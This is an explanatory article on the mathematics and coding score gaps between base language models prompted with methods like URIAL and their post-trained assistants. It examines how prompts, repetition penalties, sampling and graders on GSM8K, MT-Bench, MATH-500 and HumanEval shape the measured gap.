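# Mathematics and coding gaps between prompted base models and tuned assistants

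## Base models, tuned assistants and three readings of a score gap

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. A tuned assistant, also called an instruct or chat model, is a base model that a developer has trained further, and all of this further training is called post-training. Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot is using a tuned assistant. A base model can also act as an assistant if given a good enough prompt, and in ordinary conversation it can come close to a tuned assistant. On mathematics and programming, the prompted base model usually scores lower, sometimes by a wide margin, and researchers disagree about why. Post-training may have given the assistant an ability that the base model lacked, the base model may have the ability but fail to show it, or the test may have been unfair to base models.

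### How a base model becomes an assistant

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. During pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token at each position slightly more probable. To generate text, the computer picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

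Much of that text is mathematics and code. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta pretrained its largest model on 15.6 trillion tokens, with a mix of roughly 25% mathematical and reasoning text and 17% code. That is more than six trillion tokens of mathematics, reasoning and code before post-training. Many developers now also end base training with mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data, often rich in mathematics, code and reasoning text.

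Post-training is much shorter than base training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter version of its open model took about 47 days of base training and about nine days of post-training, including repeated runs to find good settings. Post-training usually has three stages.

Supervised fine-tuning continues the same next-token training on example instructions paired with good answers. The model learns from these what a reply looks like and where it ends, and it may learn more, depending on the examples. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) started from Llama 3.1 base models and used about 939,000 prompts at this stage, about half of which were mathematics or coding problems. If a score rises after such training, the cause could be the format of the examples or their content.

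Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better. In direct preference optimisation, which was used to train both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, the developer adjusts the weights so that the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the older method that turned the base model GPT-3 into the assistant InstructGPT. People ranked several answers, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained GPT-3 to give answers with a high predicted rank.

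Reinforcement learning on checkable answers trains a model on its own attempts, without needing example solutions or rankings. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer or runs the code, and the attempt earns a reward only if it passes. Training then makes attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. If the model never solves a problem, it has no rewarded attempts at that problem to learn from.

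### Why a base model may not answer, and how a prompt can help

A base model produces likely continuations, so it may continue a bare question with more questions. On a web page, a question can appear in a list of exam questions or open a forum thread that nobody replied to. In a sample that OpenAI published with InstructGPT, GPT-3 received a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It continued with similar requests about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage."

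Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, list four things base models tend to do with a bare query: repeat it, invent more questions, add context around it, or answer it badly. They address this without changing the model, by putting a prompt called URIAL before the query. URIAL starts with a set of rules for a helpful and honest assistant, followed by three fixed examples, each a question with an answer in an assistant's style. When a new question follows these examples, the most likely continuation is an answer in the same style. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long, and none of the three examples is a mathematics or coding problem.

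In-context alignment makes a base model act as an assistant through its prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers can use it as a control. A tuned assistant's abilities could come from any stage of its training, but a prompted base model has had no post-training, so its abilities must come from pretraining or the prompt. URIAL's thousand-token prompt covers renewable energy and interrogating suspects, and contains no algebra. The control is less clean if the developer put instructions and worked reasoning into the base model's training data. Lin and colleagues found that URIAL could match some tuned assistants in general conversation, but they still expected coding and mathematics to need tuning.

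### The tests

Five tests recur in the experiments on the gap.

- MT-Bench is the work of Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. It has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories, among them mathematics and coding. A strong model, originally GPT-4, marks each turn out of 10.
- GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, some 1,000 of them for testing, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
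- MATH-500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH, a larger and much harder collection of competition problems.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A year's two papers hold only 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than three points.
- HumanEval has 164 short Python problems. The model receives the opening of a function with a description of its purpose and writes the rest, and the code must pass automatic tests. The format suits a base model, since the task is to continue a document.

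Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Cobbe and colleagues, who called pass@k "test@N", fine-tuned a model on GSM8K for 100 rounds. Its pass@1 rose more or less steadily, while its pass@100 peaked in the first few rounds and then fell sharply.

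The size of the gap also depends on the test. Zheng and colleagues compared LLaMA-13B, a base model, with Vicuna-13B, an assistant tuned from it on chat conversations. On MT-Bench, the base model averaged 2.61 and the assistant 6.39. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge run with five examples in the prompt, they scored 47.0 and 52.1.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Results like the last one may suggest that post-training changes how a model responds far more than what it knows or can do. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. They wrote that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their word for later training, "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users."

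They reasoned that if later training mostly sets style, a small number of examples should be enough. So they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no preference training or reinforcement learning. Human raters compared its answers to 300 test prompts with GPT-4's and judged them equal or better 43% of the time. These ratings are good evidence of how well the answers please readers, but weaker evidence of whether the model gets a sum right. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, also point out that the hypothesis leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, and that supporters and critics have interpreted them differently.

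### Three readings of a lower score

In one GSM8K problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets six. A base model can be marked wrong on this problem for different reasons.

The base model might answer 8, yet reach 6 when the prompt leads it to write out its steps first, which is called a chain of thought. The model then has a latent capability, an ability that it already has but does not show under the given prompt. Alternatively, it might fail under every prompt anyone tries and succeed only after training on problems of this sort. That pattern suggests an acquired capability, which the base model lacked and post-training added. A third possibility is that the model writes 6, continues into an invented question about muffins, and ends on 15, which the grading program records as its answer. The low score is then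 a measurement artefact. Most real gaps are probably a mix of the three.

OpenAI suggested in 2022 that its post-training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. This argument was never strong, since a small amount of well-aimed practice can teach a narrow skill. It has weakened as post-training has grown. Olmo 3's post-training took nine days, about a sixth of its total training time. Direct measurements are better evidence. Vergara-Browne and colleagues counted every bit needed to adapt a model to a task, including the script and any compressed prompt, data or extra weights. With no adaptation, the three pretrained models they tried scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. An adaptation of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Half a kilobyte seems too little to teach arithmetic, and much more plausibly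 it supplied a way of laying out an answer. Layout can greatly affect GSM8K scores. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give only the final answer, it scored 5.2%, compared with 20.6% with written-out solutions.

Developers, for their part, describe post-training as a source of ability. The Llama team report strong improvements in coding and reasoning at that stage, and Lambert and colleagues give scores for their 8-billion-parameter model after each step:

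| After | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval (pass@10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.2 | 31.5 | 86.2 |
| Preference training | 84.3 | 42.0 | 83.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 87.6 | 43.7 | 83.9 |

The gains in mathematics are real, but the table doesn't show where they came from. If a model solves a problem one time in three before reinforcement learning and nine times in ten afterward, it has become more reliable at something it could already do. A score that the pretrained model cannot reach by other methods is better evidence of acquired capability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not get the pretrained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, above 58.4% on GSM8K with any method they tried, including fine-tuning, while its post-trained version reached 82.8%. Even this comparison is flawed, as they acknowledge, because the post-training data included GSM8K's own training problems.

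Measurement artefacts affect scores even among tuned models. Lambert and colleagues trace many of the lowest scores in their comparisons to models that broke the required answer format or repeated themselves. That is probably why Qwen 2.5 72B scored 34.2 on a reading-comprehension test where the 7-billion-parameter version scored 54.4. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which repairing a prompt template raised scores more than reinforcement learning did. Graders also make errors, which can hide a gap as easily as create one. On ten MT-Bench mathematics questions, each judged twice with the order of the two answers swapped, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. When it was given a reference solution, the number fell to three.

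An error in the answer key penalizes any model that solves the problem correctly, whether base or tuned. In one example problem that Cobbe and colleagues print, about sodas at a party, the key gives 11 where the correct answer is 14. They estimate that fewer than 2% of problems have faults serious enough to matter.

### The recovered share

Elicitation is any means of getting a model to show a latent capability, such as a better prompt or a request for written-out steps. The recovered share is the part of the gap that better elicitation closes:

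recovered share = (elicited score − prompted score) ÷ (tuned score − prompted score)

In an invented example, a base model scores 40 on a test with an ordinary prompt and 70 with a better one, while the tuned assistant scores 75. The better prompt closes 30 points of the original 35-point gap, so the recovered share is about 86%.

The figure is reliable only if the assistant is also tested with the better prompt. If that prompt would have raised the assistant's score from 75 to 85, for example, the fair gap was 45 points and the share drops to 67%. The elicitation must also not teach the model anything new. A fixed prompt with no mathematics in it easily meets this condition, but fine-tuning on thousands of solved problems does not.

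A base model's success is also stronger evidence about its abilities than its failure. If it scores 70 under a prompt that taught it nothing, it already had the ability to score 70. If nobody can get it past 70, the tuned assistant's remaining five-point lead may reflect an acquired capability, or a prompt nobody has written may close the gap. Vergara-Browne and colleagues face the same limit in mathematical form. No procedure can compute the length of the shortest adaptation that reaches a given score, so their measurements are upper bounds.

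## Category scores on MT-Bench for base models prompted with three examples

### The comparison behind URIAL

Lin and colleagues based URIAL on a token-by-token comparison of base models and assistants. They gave 1,000 queries to an assistant, which always chose its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same text up to that point and checked where it ranked the assistant's token. With Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the assistant's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The models differed mostly on tokens related to style and caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and the differences were larger near the start of an answer.

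They concluded that the assistant's knowledge comes mainly from pretraining. The evidence is fairly convincing for factual questions. In an answer about the creators of Superman, the base model's most likely next word was "writers" where the assistant's was "artists", and both are acceptable. The evidence is weaker for mathematics. The base model always continues from the assistant's own text, so by the middle of a solution the method is already set. Averaging over tokens also gives a decisive number the same weight as a comma. At the average rate, a 200-token solution would have about 16 positions where the assistant's token is outside the base model's top three, and just one of them could decide whether the solution is right.

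Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 and ChatGPT score answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. With URIAL, the base model Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, while its developer's own assistant averaged 4.44. Llama 2 70B also scored slightly higher than its assistant (4.74 to 4.67), but Llama 2 7B scored slightly lower (4.33 to 4.47). Most of these six qualities concern presentation, and only part of the test was mathematics or code, so a model could get many calculations wrong without lowering its average much. In the results by task, the open models, both prompted and tuned, were weaker than OpenAI's at coding and mathematics.

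A longer version of URIAL with eight examples, including one on mathematics and one on coding, made little difference overall. Mistral 7B's average went from 4.63 to 4.62. Llama 2 7B's rose from 4.33 to 4.37, but only because its safety score rose, and the other five scores all fell. These averages can't show whether the new examples helped with mathematics or coding.

### Nine pairs by category

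MT-Bench is better suited to this comparison because it scores mathematics and coding separately. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compares nine base models prompted with URIAL with the assistants their developers tuned from them. The table gives the full scores for Llama 3.1 8B, then the average gap in each category. Extraction means pulling facts from a supplied text, and STEM means questions about science and engineering.

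| Category | Llama 3.1 8B with URIAL | Llama 3.1 8B assistant | Gap | Mean gap, all nine pairs | Mean gap, three Llama 3 and 3.1 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4.35 | 6.40 | 2.05 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Mathematics | 3.25 | 6.50 | 3.25 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Reasoning | 3.95 | 5.70 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Extraction | 5.95 | 8.78 | 2.83 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Humanities | 9.00 | 9.80 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Roleplay | 6.95 | 9.00 | 2.05 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
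| STEM | 8.00 | 8.60 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Writing | 7.60 | 9.20 | 1.60 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| All | 6.13 | 8.00 | 1.87 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The Llama 3.1 8B assistant scores twice as high as the prompted base model in mathematics, its widest gap in any of the eight categories. The gap in coding, however, is the same as in roleplay.

Across all nine pairs, the average gap is about 1.5 in mathematics and 1.6 in coding, compared with 1.8 in writing. Base models are trained on an enormous amount of good prose, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain the gap in writing. Since the gaps are similar in all three categories, the more likely cause is something that affects all of a base model's answers, such as a poor fit between the prompt and the task. This pattern favours a latent capability or a measurement artefact over an acquired capability as the explanation.

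However, GPT-4's unusually wide gap in writing (3.55) raises the average for that category. Without the GPT-4 pair, the average writing gap falls to about 1.5, level with mathematics. Several of the older assistants were also poor at mathematics. The Mistral 7B v0.2 assistant scored 3.40 in mathematics, and its prompted base model scored 3.35. This small gap shows that the assistant's post-training brought little visible gain in mathematics, but it doesn't show how much post-training with a greater focus on mathematics could add.

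In the Llama 3 and 3.1 pairs, the gaps grow to about 3.1 in mathematics and 2.5 in coding, almost entirely because the assistants improved. Between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, the assistant's score rose from 4.10 to 7.35 in mathematics and from 3.75 to 7.85 in coding. The prompted base model's score rose only from 3.60 to 3.80 in mathematics and from 4.15 to 4.35 in coding.

Strong base models' mathematics and coding scores under URIAL may be too low, because such models can evidently score well below their ability with this prompt, even in subjects that weaker models handle easily. Llama 3 70B scored worse than Llama 2 70B in extraction (6.20, down from 7.70), humanities (8.00, down from 9.75) and writing (8.10, down from 9.50). A larger training set is unlikely to have made the model worse at finding facts in a passage. GPT-4's base model is a clearer case, scoring 5.93 in humanities,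 where the far weaker Llama 2 7B scored 8.08. If the mathematics and coding scores were accurate, they would be good evidence that the models acquire these abilities in post-training, since they would mean that Meta trained Llama 3 on several times as much text as Llama 2 and it got almost no better at mathematics or code until post-training.

The extraction gap supports the same conclusion. At about 3.4, it is the widest category gap in the three Llama 3 and 3.1 pairs, even though the question already contains the answers. Extraction requires a model to follow instructions about what to return and how to format it. Post-training may well improve that skill, and this is a much more likely explanation than that it taught a 70-billion-parameter model to understand the text.

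### Follow-up questions

Each category score averages the two turns of MT-Bench's questions, but URIAL's examples have only one turn. The examples therefore show a base model how to answer an opening question but not how to answer a follow-up, such as a request to revise the first answer.

Over the nine pairs, the mean gap is much larger in the second turn (about 2.0) than in the first (about 0.8). For the Llama 3 and 3.1 pairs, it is 1.3 in the first turn and 2.9 in the second, so about two thirds of their overall gap comes from the second turn. Llama 3 70B accounts for much of this. Its prompted base model scored 7.71 in the first turn, slightly more than Llama 2 70B, but only 5.09 in the second.

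Better examples narrow the gap in second-turn scores. Zhao and colleagues extended each of URIAL's three examples with a follow-up question and answer written by GPT-4o, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. The score reached 6.71 when they instead combined URIAL's examples with three two-turn examples from SkillMix and marked the two groups off from each other. The model's tuned assistant version scored 7.73, so this second prompt closed about 58% of the gap. SkillMix is a set of general instructions and answers rather than a mathematics course, so the gain probably reflects ability the base model already had.

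Zhao and colleagues do not split their category scores by turn, so it is unclear how much of the mathematics gap of 3.1 would remain if the test stopped after the first question. Follow-up questions in mathematics often build on the first answer, so a model that gets the first answer wrong may lose marks on both. This could make the mathematics gap especially sensitive to the second turn.

### The penalty on repeated tokens

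Zhao and colleagues ran every model at temperature zero, so each one always chose the top-scoring token. For the base models only, they added a repetition penalty of 1.15, which lowers the score of any token that has already appeared. Researchers use this penalty because base models tend to get stuck in loops.

Mathematics and code both need repetition, because a solution has to reuse the numbers in the question and a program has to spell a variable's name the same way every time. The usual repetition penalty divides a repeated token's raw score by a fixed number, here 1.15, if the score is positive. Suppose the correct next token is 48, which has already appeared and has a raw score of 20, and the runner-up is 47, which has not appeared and has a raw score of 18. The penalty lowers the score for 48 to about 17.4, so the model writes 47. One such error is enough to ruin a calculation, while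 in an essay the same penalty might only replace a word with a synonym.

Direct tests on other models support this concern. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) found the best GSM8K scores at a penalty of 0.9, which slightly encourages repetition, and lower scores as the penalty increased. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, a penalty of 1.2 helped slightly. So the same setting can raise a model's scores in conversation and lower them in arithmetic. The effect on code can be much larger. In *Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation* (2025), a repetition penalty cut accuracy on HumanEval from 30.1% to 9.2%, and on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, from 39.6% to 14.3%. The drop depends on the strength of the penalty, so a setting of 1.15 could reduce accuracy much less. According to *LZ Penalty* (2025), the penalty also doesn't reliably prevent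 loops, because it ignores how many times a token has appeared.

The three categories with the widest gaps in the Llama 3 and 3.1 pairs are extraction, mathematics and coding. All three depend on copying tokens exactly, which fits the penalty explanation well. But the base models of Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1 ran with the same penalty and still beat their assistants in both extraction and coding, so the penalty probably accounts for only some of the Llama 3 gap. Zhao and colleagues turned it off in some runs, but they report only overall first-turn scores for these. Rerunning the Llama 3 models without the penalty and scoring each category separately would be an easy way to check.

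Decoding settings also explain much of URIAL's apparent success. With temperature zero and the penalty on, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 in the first turn without examples or rules, and 7.00 with URIAL. At higher temperatures, the unprompted base model did much worse, while the assistant's score hardly changed. So post-training, among other things, makes good answers likely enough that random sampling rarely fails to produce them.

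### Twenty marks and a model as grader

Each category score averages only 20 marks, from ten questions with two turns each. Raising one answer from the lowest mark, 1, to the highest, 10, increases the category score by 0.45. The Llama 3.1 8B gap in mathematics is equivalent to about seven of the 20 answers making that jump, which is too many to attribute to chance. The average gaps in writing and mathematics differ by about 0.3, less than the effect of one such jump per pair, so the ranking of the nine-pair averages is not very reliable. The three Llama 3 and 3.1 pairs are also not fully independent, since one developer made them all with similar methods.

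GPT-4's marking is fairly stable when repeated. Over three runs with the Mistral 7B v0.2 assistant, the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.06. The marking can still be biased, though, and it depends on how well-behaved an answer is as well as whether it is correct. When Zhao and colleagues gave this assistant URIAL's three questions with their answers removed, it sometimes answered all of them along with the real question. Its first-turn score fell from 7.92 to 4.29, although its knowledge had not changed. A base model that solves a problem and then runs on into another one could lose marks the same way.

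More lenient grading can reverse the order of the models. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, tested Llama 2 on factual questions and checked only whether the first sentence of each reply contained the correct answer. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 42.2% when given just the question and 34.3% with URIAL, while the chat version scored 29.4%. These questions test recall, so the result doesn't show that the base model can calculate, but it does show how much a comparison can depend on whether the grader penalizes text after the answer.

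Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 also sometimes accepts wrong mathematical answers as correct, which would tend to make a real gap look smaller. The grading errors can therefore raise or lower scores, and an MT-Bench score of 3.25 cannot be converted into a percentage of problems solved.

Different laboratories also get different gaps from the same models. Huang and colleagues measured an overall score of 3.35 for Llama 2 7B with URIAL in their own MT-Bench comparison, while Zhao and colleagues report 4.83. The chat model's score was also lower, but by less, so the gap between the two grew from 1.70 to 2.36. For Llama 2 70B, the gap grew from 0.09, nearly a tie, to 0.97, a clear lead for the chat model.

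### What the examples show, and how many help

URIAL exists in several versions. The one Zhao and colleagues print keeps the renewable energy example from Lin and colleagues' version but replaces the other two with an example about deep-frying a turkey and a word problem from the GSM8K training set. In the word problem, Natalia sells hair clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the answer works through the steps to a total of 72. None of the examples contains code, although the rules mention both mathematical and coding problems.

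If the base models all received this version, they saw one worked calculation and no program, so a missing demonstration would not explain the mathematics gap, which is wider than the coding gap for Llama 3 and 3.1. One easy sum may still do little to help the models with MT-Bench's harder questions. It is also unclear which version produced each score. The code repository of AI2, the institute that developed the prompt, offers several versions, and Zhao and colleagues took seven of the nine URIAL results from it. AI2's own list of results includes the Llama 2 scores but none for Llama 3 or 3.1.

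The examples seem to work mostly by showing the base model what an answer looks like. In the first turn, Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.25 with no examples and 6.95 with URIAL's three. It still scored 6.83 with the three answers alone. Pairing each question with the wrong answer from the set lowered the score to 5.69, so the content matters when it visibly clashes with the question. Zhao and colleagues also compared next-token probabilities in Mistral 7B v0.2 with and without URIAL and found a substantial difference only in the first few tokens of a reply, which makes it unlikely that the prompt teaches any mathematics. Lin and colleagues likewise found that base models and assistants differ most at the start of an answer.

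Zhao and colleagues prompted Mistral 7B v0.2 with up to about 50 SkillMix examples and Llama 3.1 8B with up to about 250. First-turn scores rose, then stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples, and remained below the assistants' scores. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse with more than 100 examples. Second-turn scores fell as the number of examples grew, probably because each example had only one turn.

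Choosing the examples carefully works better than piling them up. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates as a fourth example, kept the one that produced the highest MT-Bench score, and repeated the search for a fifth and a sixth. Llama 3.1 8B's first-turn score rose from 6.95 to 7.81, while the assistant's was 8.27. The recovered share is

(7.81 − 6.95) ÷ (8.27 − 6.95) ≈ 65%.

This figure is somewhat inflated because the search used the same questions as the final test. On AlpacaEval, which the search did not use, the same six examples raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo only from 7.3% to 8.2%. A fair comparison is unlikely to require giving the assistant the better prompt too. When Zhao and colleagues gave URIAL to the Mistral 7B v0.2 assistant, its first-turn score fell from 7.92 to 7.58.

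Fine-tuning on SkillMix took Mistral 7B v0.2 past the plateau that prompting reached after 10 to 30 examples, which suggests that the plateau was not the limit of what the base model can do. In the first turn, prompting and fine-tuning performed almost identically with up to 50 examples, but fine-tuning kept improving with more and nearly reached the assistant's level with 4,000. In Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples just to match the best prompt. The examples cover general skills, such as planning a training programme, so Mistral's extra gain more likely comes from better use of existing abilities than from new ones. Zhao and colleagues report these results only for MT-Bench as a whole, so it is unclear whether mathematics and coding also improved.

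The newest pair in the comparison dates from mid-2024. AI2 also ran *URIAL-Bench*, a public leaderboard for base models under this prompt, but in March 2025 its latest addition was DBRX, a model from about a year earlier. Developers have since added more worked reasoning to base training, which should help prompted base models, and more reinforcement learning to post-training, which should help assistants. The gap in current models could therefore be wider or narrower than in these nine pairs.

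## How prompts, sampling and graders change the measured gap

Standard mathematics tests have one correct answer per problem, so unlike MT-Bench, they don't rely on follow-up questions or on scores from a model judge. Researchers still have to choose a prompt, a way of sampling answers and a program to grade them. These choices can turn a clear lead for the tuned assistant into a lead for the base model on the same problems.

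### Eight pairs with twenty attempts per problem

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compares eight pairs of a base model and its assistant, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. Each model attempted each problem 20 times. The score is pass@20, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of the 20 attempts is correct. Each cell of the table gives the base model's score, followed by the assistant's.

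| Pair | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, eight examples | MATH-500, standard grader | MATH-500, Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5 / 84.8 | 83.3 / 85.8 | 75.0 / 78.0 | 73.8 / 79.0 |
| SmolLM 3B | 86.5 / 72.0 | 93.3 / 90.1 | 72.0 / 86.2 | 70.2 / 81.8 |
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7 / 61.9 | 73.9 / 81.3 | 29.0 / 67.2 | 33.6 / 64.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.7 / 67.9 | 93.0 / 96.1 | 85.8 / 73.4 | 83.0 / 83.0 |
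| Qwen3 14B | 97.7 / 67.0 | 96.2 / 97.4 | 88.8 / 78.0 | 85.2 / 84.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 / 58.2 | 95.4 / 91.5 | 52.6 / 59.8 | 53.2 / 56.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.6 / 69.9 | 97.1 / 95.8 | 89.8 / 95.2 | 86.0 / 89.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9 / 67.6 | 97.9 / 95.8 | 93.8 / 94.2 | 89.0 / 88.6 |

Base models and their assistants differ little on GSM8K when the prompt includes eight worked examples. Four of the eight base models beat their assistants, including Llama 3 70B by 95.4% to 91.5%, and the other four lose. Without examples, seven of the eight assistants score lower than their base models, with the Llama 3 70B assistant trailing by 32.7 points.

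A fault in the test set-up seems a more likely explanation for Munjal and colleagues' results than the one they suggest, that instruction tuning makes models more dependent on examples. Without examples, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 assistant scored 84.8% on GSM8K, while Kimi K2's assistant, which is more than a thousand times larger, scored 67.6%. Kimi K2's assistant also scored 94.2% on the much harder MATH-500, so it can almost certainly solve grade-school word problems.

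The answer format may partly explain this result. The assistants had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a strict data format, and a repair program fixed some of the malformed replies. The base models could write freely, and a small language model then extracted the first final answer from each reply. Eight examples may have shown the assistants what an acceptable answer looked like. However, if the MATH-500 runs used the same JSON prompt, the format can't fully explain the result.

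### Twenty different attempts against twenty similar ones

Munjal and colleagues also sampled the two kinds of model differently. For the base models, they used chain-of-thought decoding, which starts one answer with each of the 20 most likely first tokens and then always picks the most likely next token. A different first token can lead to a different way of solving the problem.

The assistants instead generated 20 answers at a temperature of 0.05. A model divides each token's raw score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. If the top token's raw score is 0.5 higher than the runner-up's, the top token is about 1.6 times as likely at a temperature of 1, but about 22,000 times as likely at 0.05. An assistant's 20 answers were therefore probably nearly identical, and its pass@20 close to its ordinary accuracy.

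This favours the base models a great deal. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in one attempt out of ten. With 20 independent attempts, its pass@20 is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

Attempts from chain-of-thought decoding aren't independent, so the real benefit could be smaller. The Llama 3 70B base model's pass@20 of 95.4% shows that it can reach a correct solution to nearly every GSM8K problem from one of its 20 most likely openings. This is good evidence of a latent capability, but it doesn't show that the base model is more reliable than its assistant. Munjal and colleagues left testing the assistants with the same sampling method to future work.

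Because the sampling favours base models, an assistant's lead is more convincing. On MATH-500, tuning raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 29.0% to 67.2%, a gap of 38.2 points, or 30.6 with the other grader. This is the study's best evidence that tuning added a capability, although a better prompt might narrow the gap.

Munjal and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly helps small models, but their MATH-500 results fit this only loosely. The SmolLM 3B assistant gained 14.2 points, while the smallest assistant, Qwen3 0.6B, gained just 3.0. The pairs also come from five developers with different training data, so they differ in more than size.

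### Two graders for the same test

A MATH-500 answer can be a fraction or a formula, which models write in LaTeX, a typesetting language. LaTeX often allows several ways to write the same answer, and a grading program has to recognize them all.

With the standard grader, the Qwen3 14B base model scores 88.8% and its assistant 78.0%, a gap of 10.8 points. With Math-Verify, a grader designed to compare mathematical expressions, the base model scores 85.2% and the assistant 84.4%, so the gap shrinks to 0.8 points. Switching to Math-Verify also eliminates the Qwen3 8B base model's 12.4-point lead and changes which model leads in the Kimi K2 pair.

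Neither grader is fully reliable. Munjal and colleagues checked some answers by hand and found that Math-Verify had rejected a correct fraction because the model used a different LaTeX command to display it. Both graders rejected a plain "C" where the answer key had the letter in brackets. Such errors could easily produce a gap of a few points on this test.

The choice of grader also affects a claim about robustness. Munjal and colleagues tested four assistants on MATH-Perturb-Hard, a set of 279 problems adapted from MATH so that the familiar method no longer works. The Qwen3 14B assistant's score fell from 78.0% on MATH-500 to 39.8% on the altered problems, which they take as a sign that tuning gives models brittle skills. Under Math-Verify, the score fell from 84.4% to 68.1%, less than half as far. They report no base-model scores on the altered problems, so it's unclear whether those scores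 would have fallen less.

### Doubtful figures for medical calculations

Munjal and colleagues also used MedCalc, a set of about 1,000 clinical calculations, to test whether the benefits of tuning carry over to another field. Without examples, the base model scored higher overall in six of the eight pairs.

Some of these figures look like copying errors. The base models of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B have identical scores, to two decimal places, in six of the seven MedCalc categories and differ by less than a point in the seventh, even though they are about 30 points apart on GSM8K without examples. The row for the Qwen3 0.6B base model with one example also matches the row for the Qwen3 8B base model with none. The two 3-billion-parameter pairs have the widest gaps, at 22.6 and 33.1 points. In the other six pairs, the base models lead by an average of 4.6 points.

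Lucky guesses may explain part of the remaining gap. Clinical scores for risk, severity and diagnosis are often small whole numbers, so a model with 20 varied attempts has a fair chance of guessing the right one. The tiny Qwen3 0.6B base model scored 93.3% on diagnosis but only 30.3% on laboratory calculations. Kimi K2's assistant trailed its base model by 28.3 points on diagnosis but led it by 10.7 on laboratory calculations. Better reasoning in the base models would not obviously produce this pattern.

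### One base model, three scores

The prompt alone can move a base model's score by more than 30 points. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can post-train small base models. They measured each base model's starting score with a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Base models may have seen few such markers in training. The researchers then retested the base models with a plain prompt containing examples instead of the template.

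The table combines these plain-prompt scores with the template and assistant scores that *ANDES* (2026) lists for each model.

| Base model | Test | With chat template | Plain prompt with examples | Tuned assistant | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | GSM8K | 41.9 | 74.4 | 93.8 | 63% |
| Qwen3 4B | HumanEval | 36.6 | 67.7 | 77.4 | 76% |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 21.1 | 52.9 | 82.2 | 52% |
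| SmolLM3 3B | HumanEval | 6.1 | 32.4 | 70.1 | 41% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | GSM8K | 12.7 | 46.7 | 88.5 | 45% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | HumanEval | 7.9 | 25.2 | 68.9 | 28% |
| Gemma 3 4B | GSM8K | 6.1 | 6.0 | 83.6 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HumanEval | 0.6 | 0.5 | 69.5 | 0% |

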